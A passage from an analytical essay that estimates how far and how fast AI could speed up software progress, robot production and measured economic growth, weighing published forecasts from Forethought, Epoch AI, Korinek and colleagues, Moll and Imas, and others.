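| All the Sun's energy | a further billionfold | physics, with no allowance for cost or time |

The software figure comes from a comparison with human learning:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations in the brain.
2. Training an AI system as capable as the best people might take 10^29 operations. Forethought got this number by assuming that a future GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If each operation is equally useful, AI training is then about 100,000 times less efficient than human learning.
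3. The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Better data and better algorithms might add another factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion.

Multiplying the two gaps gives a gain of between a billionfold and a quadrillionfold, with a trillionfold in the middle. Better algorithms have recently made training about three times as efficient each year, so a trillionfold gain would equal about 25 years of software progress at that pace. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same estimate, although its summary gives ten trillion instead of a trillion.

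The second step depends on how much computing power AI needs to match the best researchers. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030. If AI matches the best researchers sooner, with a run of 10^27 operations, the gap to human learning is only a thousandfold and the total room shrinks to ten billionfold. The third step is even weaker, because young children spend years learning how the physical and social world works, and better teaching might not shorten that time by much.

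The range in the third step comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Davidson said in a comment that he had asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain, then had others review their guesses. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very large explosions more likely. Widening it in both directions would also make small ones more likely.

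### How large a burst in software could be

Davidson and Houlden also estimate the returns ratio for AI software. Their central value is 1.2, just above the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the ratio stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took a month, efficiency would become infinite in about nine months.

The ratio has to fall as software approaches its limit. Suppose it falls in a straight line and reaches zero when efficiency has doubled as many times as it can. Suppose also that computing power is fixed and AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

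| Returns ratio at the start | Total room for improvement | Gain at which growth stops accelerating | Gain after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | trillionfold | never accelerates | about 7-fold |
| 1.2 | billionfold | 30-fold | about 4,600-fold |
| 1.2 | trillionfold | 100-fold | about 17,000-fold |
| 1.2 | quadrillionfold | 300-fold | about 54,000-fold |
| 3.6 | trillionfold | about 500 millionfold | see below |

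In the central case, acceleration ends after software efficiency has risen a hundredfold, with ten of the twelve possible tenfold gains remaining. Software then keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Efficiency reaches a thousand times its starting level after about eight months and a million times after nearly three years.

Falling returns slow growth much earlier than the logistic term does, because they reduce it from the first doubling, while the logistic term hardly matters until A is within a factor of ten of its ceiling. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The starting ratio matters most, and its range is partly based on data. Moving the ceiling a millionfold changes the first year's gain only about 12-fold.

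The central case falls between two of the scenarios that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible. In one, a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and growth speeds up again only when AI has automated chip design and production. In the other, software improves at least a millionfold within months, which shortens the delays in making chips, so the later stages start quickly.

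### When the loop can't get any shorter

With a starting ratio of 3.6, the calculation gives a gain of several hundred millionfold in less than three months. Developers need about that long to train a single leading model, so the number can't be taken seriously as a forecast. Ord doubts that quicker improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, could produce such a large gain on their own.

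Ord therefore thinks the acceleration probably ends when the generation time stops falling. He divides the explosion into four phases. In the first, human researchers drive exponential growth. In the second, AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate climbs. In the third, the loop can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed. In the fourth, growth levels off near a ceiling. This assumes that each loop improves AI by a constant factor. If each loop instead added a fixed amount, progress after the second phase would be linear.

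The height of the ceiling matters again in the third phase. In the earlier example with a minimum generation time of one month, efficiency passes a million times its starting level after about 37 months and a trillion times after 57. With no minimum, going from the first level to the second would take only about four months.

Ord argues for a minimum qualitatively and doesn't estimate its length. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) could conceivably double every day or so eventually, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Even then, a trillionfold gain is only 40 doublings, so software alone could sustain that pace for at most 40 days.

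### Chips and electricity

Chips and power can grow by much more than a thousandfold increase requires, but that growth takes years. The physical limit in the table comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per operation, so the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

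The estimate for electricity is already out of date. In early 2025, Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% and thought it could rise to 10–30%. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. If the figure is 30 gigawatts, AI already uses almost 1% of the world's average supply of about 3,500 gigawatts, and its use could grow about 12- to 35-fold before reaching 10–30% of that supply.

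AI could use up that room quickly. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months. If AI's total power use grew as fast, it would reach 10% of today's electricity supply in about three years and 30% in a little over four. Further growth would depend on how fast the world can build power stations.

Construction times already limit the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory and two to five years for data centres of more than a gigawatt. Developers can overlap some of this work by building large sites in stages, and the size of the largest site was still growing at its usual pace in September 2026.

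The trend that would multiply Nvidia's computing capacity 4,100-fold in ten years looks difficult to sustain. If chips became twice as energy-efficient every two years, they would be 32 times as efficient after ten years, and power use would still have to grow 128-fold. That would take it from 30 gigawatts to about 3,800, more than the world's entire present electricity supply.

If software keeps improving, research labour could increase a thousandfold without more chips or electricity. In the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, software improves 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply AI labour about 9,500-fold in a decade on the same chips. A shortage of electricity is therefore more likely to prevent the ten-millionfold increase in that scenario than the thousandfold one. If software stalls early, electricity becomes the main limit on both.

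### How fast factories and robots could multiply

New power stations, chip factories and laboratories all need physical work. If robots could do all of it, including building more robots, the supply of equipment could also grow faster and faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots and factories could double at first, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to direct it.

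The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar give both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

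The second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night as well as a very good manual worker, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and cover its cost in five months. Allowing for new factories and rushed construction raises the time to between one and two years, and allowing for cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year. Both estimates use measured prices, but the adjustments are guesses. The main text gives a final figure of about a year, while the appendix gives "a few years".

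Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and five times, and Davidson and Hadshar assume the same for robots. They base the eventual limit on speed on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The total number of robots is limited by energy. With robots as efficient as the human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 of them, about 12,000 for every person alive and a billion times as many as people had built by 2025.

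A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings. If the first takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, all 30 take just under five years. A minimum doubling time of six weeks, like that of rats, raises the total to almost seven years. If the first doubling takes three years and there is no minimum, the total is more than 14 years. The starting speed therefore matters more than the minimum doubling time, so evidence about today's factories is more useful than evidence about how fast fruit flies reproduce.

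*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, but mostly for research and marketing. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China under favourable conditions and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

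Denain and Rivière also examine sudden surges in demand. In the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing took four years. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 5–10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, which is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Their estimate assumes that human managers and workers run the expansion, and they expect robots that build robots to speed it up after the first few waves of production. A doubling time of one year is therefore believable for an industry that already has capable robots and suppliers, but creating that industry would take several years.

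### The case for an early plateau

Progress could stall far below the physical limits. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack whole kinds of knowledge, such as skills that people can't put into words. AI has recently improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and more computing power may not help much on tasks where answers can't be checked.

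The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues on economic grounds that growth would plateau, because the return on extra research would fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. It compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose additional labour is worth little because it is plentiful. The comparison is weak for research, because researchers improve technology while those workers use what already exists.

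The essay's better evidence comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that US productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. The pace has changed lastingly only once in 130 years, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. On this view, AI would produce a series of S-curves as it spread through different industries, adding up to a large but temporary acceleration. The number of researchers would matter much less than whether AI is as important an invention as electricity. But the same record fits the idea production function, so it can't show that a sudden thousandfold increase in research effort would achieve little.

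A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* cites a rough historical estimate that accelerating growth continues for about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 30-fold. The estimate is based on the growth between the agricultural revolution and the point at which population growth stopped keeping up. The commenter gives it less weight than evidence about particular bottlenecks, which is sensible because it rests on a single case, and the cause of that slowdown doesn't apply to machines.

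Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but expresses less confidence that a shortage of capable workers is the main constraint on radical new technologies.

The two kinds of slowdown would also give different amounts of warning. If returns fall steadily, as in the central software case, doublings start to take longer after the seventh, and AI companies could see this in their own data while most of the possible improvement was still to come. A logistic ceiling gives much less warning, since at a tenth of the maximum, growth is only 10% slower than it would be without a ceiling.

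## From technology to measured economic growth

A century of normal progress raises the technology level about 3.5-fold. If machines do a third of production, output per person grows 1.5 times as fast as technology once investment has caught up, which is about 1.9% a year in normal times. At that rate, output per person rises 6.5-fold in a century. The same rise in a decade would require growth of about 21% a year.

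Even if technology made a century's worth of progress in ten years, measured economic growth would probably lag far behind. Businesses take time to adopt new methods, new equipment takes time to build, and GDP gives little weight to goods that become very cheap.

### Delays in adoption and investment

Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power, from the 1890s to the 1940s (Rinehart 2024, *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*). Farmers in the US Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but Corn Belt farmers took another 20 years to follow. Automatic equipment took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards.

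A constant delay doesn't slow growth in normal times, because older inventions come into use as fast as new ones appear, but it matters when invention speeds up. The table covers a decade in which researchers produce a century's worth of normal progress at a steady pace, while the technology in use follows with an average delay. People save a constant 21% of output, capital starts at three times yearly output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year.

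| Average delay before use | Progress in technology used, in normal years | Output per person after ten years (start = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4.3 | 15.7% |
| 3 years | 74 | 2.9 | 11.3% |
| 10 years | 43 | 1.9 | 6.6% |
| 20 years | 29 | 1.6 | 4.6% |

The same burst of invention could therefore produce growth of 5% or 16% a year. Even with no delay in adoption, output rises 4.3-fold instead of 6.5-fold, because ordinary saving can't pay for new capital fast enough. Most of the missing gains would come later, since adoption and investment would continue after the decade ended.

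The closest precedent is a poor country adopting technology that already exists abroad. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, notes that several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year for long stretches, and that capital accumulation limited their growth more than technological progress did. A rich country with decades of unused inventions would be in a similar position. Around 10% a year is therefore a rough guide to how fast an economy can grow while people still do most of the work.

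AI could shorten the delays by redesigning business processes. It could also loosen the limit on capital if machines did all the work of building machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on this question, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, with no other improvement in technology. That is the maximum growth rate, for an economy that concentrates on the industries it most needs for its own expansion.

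### Why cheap goods count for less

Statisticians calculate the growth of real GDP from the quantities of all the goods and services people buy, weighted by spending:

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Charles Jones illustrates the effect of these weights with software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, even unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. The first doubling of software raises GDP by 1.0% and roughly halves software's share of spending. The next doubling adds 0.5%, and the one after that 0.25%. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the limit is the 0.9% given earlier. If the elasticity were above 1, software's share would grow instead of shrinking. Farming's share of GDP shrank as farming became more productive,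 and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* builds this pattern into its weak-link argument.

An industry with a small weight in GDP can also grow very fast at first without adding much to total growth. A paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, described in the newsletter Import AI, estimates that the US "AI economy" is growing 2,000% a year. If an industry makes up 0.01% of GDP, growth of 2,000% adds only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

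Trammell shows that measured growth can even slow while an economy's productive capacity accelerates. In a version of his two-good example with invented numbers, an economy at first makes only ordinary goods, and their quantity grows 3% a year. AI then raises that growth to 20% and makes a new good possible, perhaps a treatment that slows ageing, whose quantity grows 1% a year. People soon have most of the ordinary goods they want and spend 95% of their income on the treatment. GDP growth is now 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or just under 2%.

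The economy can now make everything it made before much faster, as well as a valuable new treatment, yet its measured growth has fallen by a third. Statisticians have no earlier quantity of the treatment to compare with, so its arrival adds little to GDP. The low figure is still partly informative, because output of the good that people now want most is growing slowly. Trammell thinks economists underrate this problem but doesn't consider it a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks it is much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10%.

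### What 15% growth by 2030 would require

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, combine adoption, capital and spending weights in a model of the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. In the model AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and there are no advanced robots. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5. For small changes, the direct effect on productivity is:

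rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can do × share of that work done with AI × gain on each task

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Economists can agree on this kind of formula but disagree about its inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that the 2024 forecasts by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel were very different, although they used the same formula.

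The three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can do | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
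| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use. The answers implied a median growth rate of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario.

Faster innovation contributes almost nothing to the 15.4%. The model sets research spending at a fixed share of GDP, so 32% more GDP means 32% more research effort. With λ at 1 and β at 2.86, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but only 0.6% of it arrives by 2030. New ideas also don't help automate anything in the model. The authors call these effects "likely a lower bound", and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer thought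 the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

The scenarios therefore include nothing close to a thousandfold increase in research labour. If one occurred and ordinary equipment limited the rise in research effort to 3.3-fold, growth in the stock of ideas would initially rise from 1.67% to about 5.6% a year, according to the model's equation. In the extreme scenario, it reaches only 2.02%.

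The 15% comes instead from automating existing work, which requires AI's share of all work to grow about 2.4-fold every year. The capital requirement is harder to meet. By 2030, the extreme scenario has 56% more capital than there would be without AI. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $66 trillion. To build it by the start of 2030, the country would have to invest more than half of GDP every year from mid-2026, on top of normal investment of about a quarter of GDP.

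Korinek and colleagues do not model saving, and they acknowledge that their capital assumption exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by pointing out that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. That defence would be convincing for a few trillion dollars, but even a variant with scarcer capital, in which GDP ends up 21% higher instead of 32%, needs about $39 trillion of extra capital. Some of the reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and the capital requirement supports that reading, at least for a date as early as 2030.

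### The case for 4–5% growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving rapidly but think growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years is "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. They are responding to predictions such as Dario Amodei's of 10–15% growth, and to an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

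Moll and Imas first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows 16.6%. They bet that most people would give lower forecasts when asked about levels than when asked about growth rates. They are probably right, but this shows only that double-digit growth is hard to imagine. An economy growing 10% a year becomes 4.2 times as large in 15 years, and few people would have predicted that for the East Asian countries that came close to it.

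The main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

The five are not independent, since AI that can automate research can probably automate much other work. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would be 17%. Double-digit growth also does not need all five. The extreme scenario reaches 15% with no robots and hardly any extra innovation, so a short period of very fast growth requires neither economy-wide automation nor explosive technology.

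The speed of automation matters more than its breadth. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, cognitive labour earns about 37% of US GDP. If AI did all of this work at no cost, then with an elasticity of 0.5 the economy would be 1.6 times as large if displaced workers produced nothing elsewhere, and about 2.6 times as large if people and machines moved smoothly into the remaining work. Added to normal growth of 2%, these gains would mean growth of 5–9% a year if spread over 15 years, or 12–23% if spread over five. This calculation leaves out new technology and additional capital, but it supports Moll and Imas as long as automation takes well over a decade and machines can't do physical work.

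The falling share of spending on automated goods limits growth more in the long run than at the start. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues include an elasticity of 0.5, and growth still reaches 15% because AI takes over a large share of the work within a few years. Later, as the share of spending on automated goods shrinks, the work still left to people determines growth.

The third assumption faces two objections, and the need for investment is much the stronger, as the $66 trillion shows. The weaker objection is about demand. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that automation must eventually shrink the economy because workers are also the customers. However, every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for somebody. Total labour income in the extreme scenario is about the same as it would be without AI, and the owners of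 capital receive the entire gain. A slump would follow only if those owners neither spent nor invested the gain and governments failed to respond, which is possible for a few years but unlikely to last for 15.

Cyber incidents could be very costly in a particular year, but they would keep growth below 10% in an economy that would otherwise grow 12% only if the yearly losses increased by almost 2% of GDP every year. A single disaster, however large, lowers the level of output, and the economy can then grow quickly as it recovers.

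Explosive technology growth is the least certain assumption, for the reasons given in the earlier sections. A burst of invention in the early 2030s would also add much less to GDP than to technology by 2041 if businesses adopted the new inventions as slowly as they adopted electricity.

Together, these tests make 4–5% growth a reasonable central estimate for the next 10–15 years, but calling growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" is too strong. Growth that fast would mainly require automation within about five years and an unprecedented investment boom, and automation that soon could well happen.

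Most other published estimates are also well below 10%. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023, a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year and one of 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. A simulation by RAND, a research organisation, gives 3.8 extra points a year between 2025 and 2045 in a world with capable AI agents. The economists Wachter and Wachter estimate that the scale of AI investment implies a total of 5 to 58 extra percentage points of growth by 2030, a range that includes almost every view in this debate.

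### The argument for 30% growth

Growth stays well below 30% in every row of the table on delays, although each row includes a century's worth of technological progress. The argument for 30% growth depends on machines taking over production as well as research.

Davidson made the best-known version of the argument in 2021. He gave three reasons for taking 30% growth seriously. AI could restore the historical feedback between ideas, output and population. Growth models can produce such growth when capital replaces labour. Growth has also risen before, so it would be rash to rule out another rise. A simple curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE goes to infinity by 2047. Davidson gave more weight to recent data for near-term forecasts, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain".

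All the experts in a survey Davidson cites thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He replies that nobody had shown them the long-run acceleration of growth or asked them about advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, showed that the argument doesn't even need better technology. If AI can do any job, a growing economy can invest in more AI workers, who produce more output and pay for further AI workers. With 70% of production coming from labour, human or artificial, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

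cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The cost estimate of $15,000 is based on the price of chips and a rough figure for the computing power of the human brain. At that cost, the required saving rate is 20%, about what Western countries have historically saved. Delays of a few years in turning savings into AI workers lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

The $15,000 covers the computing needed to do a worker's thinking, but not a robot body. If each worker needs a $100,000 humanoid robot, the economy would have to save 75% of its output. That figure falls to 29% if each robot runs day and night and replaces four people. The formula also assumes that equipment lasts a long time. If chips and other capital lost 20% of their value each year, the required saving rate in the original case would rise from 20% to 33%. The argument is therefore sound for cheap, durable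 machines that can do almost everything, but much weaker for the AI of the next few years.

Rinehart objects that explosive growth requires businesses and consumers to adapt instantly. This is true in a model where output goes to infinity, but growth of 30% doesn't require instant adaptation. His examples of slow adoption are better evidence about when such growth could begin than for his objection.

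Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In the debate published by Asterisk, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10–20%. Work by Erdil and Besiroglu's successors at Epoch AI points towards faster growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth surges more easily than expected in GATE, a model that combines AI development with the wider economy, although they recommend only "moderate optimism". Davidson's later work also contains faster scenarios, including the simulated singularity within six years.

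### What the data show and what to watch

US economic growth did not accelerate up to the end of 2025. Bivens reports in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* that GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, and by 2.2% over the following year. He rejects the claim that only AI spending kept the country out of recession in 2025, though he agrees that this spending was strong. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's effects on the labour market had so far been relatively muted, despite rapid growth in its use.

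These figures can't settle the argument, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) also explains that, during an investment boom, GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge spending on data centres, and understate the productivity gains that spread to other industries. Companies often record the cost of training models as a running expense instead of an investment. One or two quarters of strong GDP growth would therefore mean little unless productivity also rose in the industries that use AI.

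The share of work done with AI should give an earlier signal than GDP. Korinek and colleagues' equations imply that it would rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2.2% at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 3.9% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Business surveys could detect a difference that large. Investment is another early sign, since growth of 15% by 2030 would require investment to rise far above its usual quarter of GDP well before then.

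The share of total spending that goes to AI services would help test the weak-link argument. If that share grows even as their prices collapse, AI services substitute for other things more easily than Jones assumes. If it peaks and then falls, as the share going to computers did, cheap cognitive work will add less and less to growth.

Physical measures such as energy use can help when GDP is misleading. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet that Matthew Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. A jump in energy use would show an industrial expansion even if spending had moved to other goods. If inventions and scientific results accelerated but neither output nor energy use did, the likely explanation would be slow adoption or scarce capital.

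MacAskill and Moll have bet on an earlier date. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US real GDP per person in some quarter before the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak excludes a rebound from a recession, and only humans count towards the population. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and one other, so both sides break even on average if MacAskill's chance of winning is 20%. The extreme scenario's growth in 2030 would be enough for him to win. Steady growth of 10% a year from 2027 to 2033 would not be enough, although it would nearly double output per person.
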